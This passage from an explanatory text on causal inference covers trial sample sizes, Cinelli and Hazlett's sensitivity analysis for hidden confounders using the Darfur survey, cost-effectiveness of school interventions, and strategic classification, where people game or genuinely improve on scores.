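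Detecting an effect that is small compared with the ordinary variation in the outcome takes a large trial. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the number of participants needed in each of two equal groups is about 16 times the variance of the outcome divided by the square of the effect. In the exam example, marks have a standard deviation of about 9.6. Suppose the school can add half an hour of practice a week, which raises marks by 3, or two hours of sleep, which raises them by 1. The trial of practice needs about 160 pupils in each group, and the trial of sleep needs about 1,450. If the extra sleep comes from starting lessons later, researchers would have to randomise whole schools, which takes even more pupils.

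Observational estimates are therefore often most useful for deciding which trial to run.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst without a trial can ask how much hidden confounding it would take to change the conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett rewrote the omitted-variable formula so that a reader can answer this from an ordinary regression table. They describe a hidden confounder with two numbers:

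- R²_X is the share of the feature's variation, after adjusting for the measured controls, that the confounder explains.
- R²_Y is the share of the outcome's variation, after adjusting for the controls and the feature, that the confounder explains.

The size of the bias is then

|bias| = standard error × √df × √(R²_Y × R²_X / (1 − R²_X))

where df is the number of cases minus the number of coefficients in the regression.

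They also summarise each estimate with a robustness value. If the confounder explains the same share of both, this is the share that would bring the estimate exactly to zero. With f equal to the t-statistic divided by √df,

robustness value = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

A confounder that explains less than this share of both the feature and the outcome cannot explain away the estimate. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adds that a confounder that explains less than this share of one could still explain away the estimate, but only if it explains more than this share of the other. The paper extends the method to treatments applied to whole groups, such as a later school start.

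Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett use the Darfur survey as an example in *sensemakr*, a guide to their software. Among 1,276 people, those injured in the attacks scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace than comparable people who were not injured (standard error 0.023, 783 degrees of freedom). The t-statistic is 4.18, which gives an f of 0.15 and a robustness value of 13.9%. A confounder that explained 13.9% of the residual variance in both injury and support for peace would be enough to reduce the estimate to zero, and one that explained 7.6% of both would be enough to make it statistically insignificant.

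To judge whether 13.9% is a lot, they compare confounders that could plausibly be missing with variables in the survey. The attackers knew little about individual villagers but singled out women, so it is hard to imagine a hidden characteristic that predicted injury within a village much better than sex did.

| Strength of the hidden confounder | Estimated effect of injury |
|---|---|
| No confounder | 0.097 |
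| As strong as sex | 0.075 |
| Twice as strong as sex | 0.053 |
| Three times as strong as sex | 0.030 (no longer significant) |
| 10% as strong as village | 0.020 |
| 20% as strong as village | −0.068 |

A confounder only a fifth as strong as village would reverse the sign. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett consider this unlikely, because some villages suffered far worse attacks than others and the regression already compares people from the same village. A reader who knows more about the attacks might disagree, but would know which claim to dispute.

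A high robustness value does not show that an effect is real. In the exam example, books have no effect on marks, but their coefficient, adjusted for sleep and skill, has a robustness value of about 71%, five times that of the Darfur estimate. Parents' help explains 80% of the variation in books and 44% of the remaining variation in marks, just enough to account for the whole coefficient. Someone who assumed that no confounder could be that strong would be wrong. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open problems in causal inference, notes that methods like these usually require direct judgements about how large the bias could plausibly be.

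Cinelli and Hazlett looked at papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017. Of the 64 that clearly described a causal strategy other than a randomised experiment, only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

### Effect, feasible change and cost

Choosing which feature to change requires knowing how much each one can be changed as well as its effect per unit, because a unit of one feature may be much harder to change than a unit of another. The expected gain is the effect per unit times the achievable change, and dividing it by the cost gives the gain per pound. Suppose the school can add two hours of sleep a week for £100 per pupil by starting later, and half an hour of supervised practice for £600 per pupil.

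| | Weight in the predictor | Effect of one unit | Feasible change | Cost per pupil | Gain in marks | Gain per £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1.6 | 0 | any | any | 0 | 0 |
| Sleep | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | £100 | 1 | 1 |
| Practice | 0 | 6 | 0.5 | £600 | 3 | 0.5 |

The predictor ranks books first among these candidates, then sleep, then practice. But spending money on books would achieve nothing. Sleep gives the largest gain per pound, and practice gives the largest gain.

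The choice between sleep and practice depends on the budget. With £100 per pupil, the school can afford only the later start. With £600, it could gain 1 mark from sleep or 3 from practice. With £700, it could do both and gain 4 marks, as long as the two effects are additive. Practice costs £200 per mark, so it is worth paying for if the school values a mark at more than £200.

The ranking can also change if the estimates are wrong. If the later start added only one hour of sleep, because pupils stayed up later, sleep and practice would give the same gain per pound. Practice would have to add 12 marks per hour, rather than 6, to match the gain per pound from the full two hours of sleep. The school therefore has more reason to check how much longer pupils would sleep than to refine its estimate for practice. The changes in sleep and practice are each less than one and a half standard deviations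 of pupils' current hours, so the straight-line estimates need little extrapolation.

### When people change a feature to improve their score

So far, the person choosing what to change has wanted a better outcome. When a score is used to decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, the people being scored choose what to change, and they want a better score. If another school admitted pupils by predicted mark, parents could buy books, and each extra shelf would raise the predicted mark by 1.6 without changing the actual mark. These purchases would also make the predictor less accurate. If they were unrelated to parents' help and had variance 1, the best weight on books would fall from 1.6 to 0.89.

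*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines improvement as responding to a score in a way that raises the outcome itself, and gaming as responding in a way that raises only the score. In its example, a company screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. This gives the company better engineers if contributing improves their skills, but not if better engineers simply tend to contribute more. Both explanations fit the same data on past applicants.

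A score does not have to reward only causes to improve the outcome. Miller and colleagues give an example with a cause X, an outcome Y = X + noise and a consequence Z = Y + noise, where the score depends only on Z. People choose how much effort to put into changing X and Z. If changing X does not affect the effort needed to change Z, people change only Z, and the outcome stays the same. But if raising X makes Z easier to raise, the outcome can improve. Suppose people gain one point for each unit of Z, and changing X by a and Z by b takes effort equivalent to a² − ab + ½b² points. They then do best by raising X by 1 and Z by 2, which raises the outcome by 1. An exam can work this way if studying is the easiest way to a higher mark, but it stops working if cheating becomes easier.

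Whoever designs the score therefore has to know what causes the outcome and how hard each change is for people to make. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure that reliably designs scores that lead to improvement could also be used to work out the causal graph, so designing such scores is at least as hard as discovering the graph.

*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues against sorting features into causal and non-causal. People often can't change a recorded feature directly, only something unrecorded that affects it, and the same rise in a test score can come from studying or from cheating. Hernán and Taubman describe the same problem. The designer has to ask what people would do to raise the feature and what else those actions would change.
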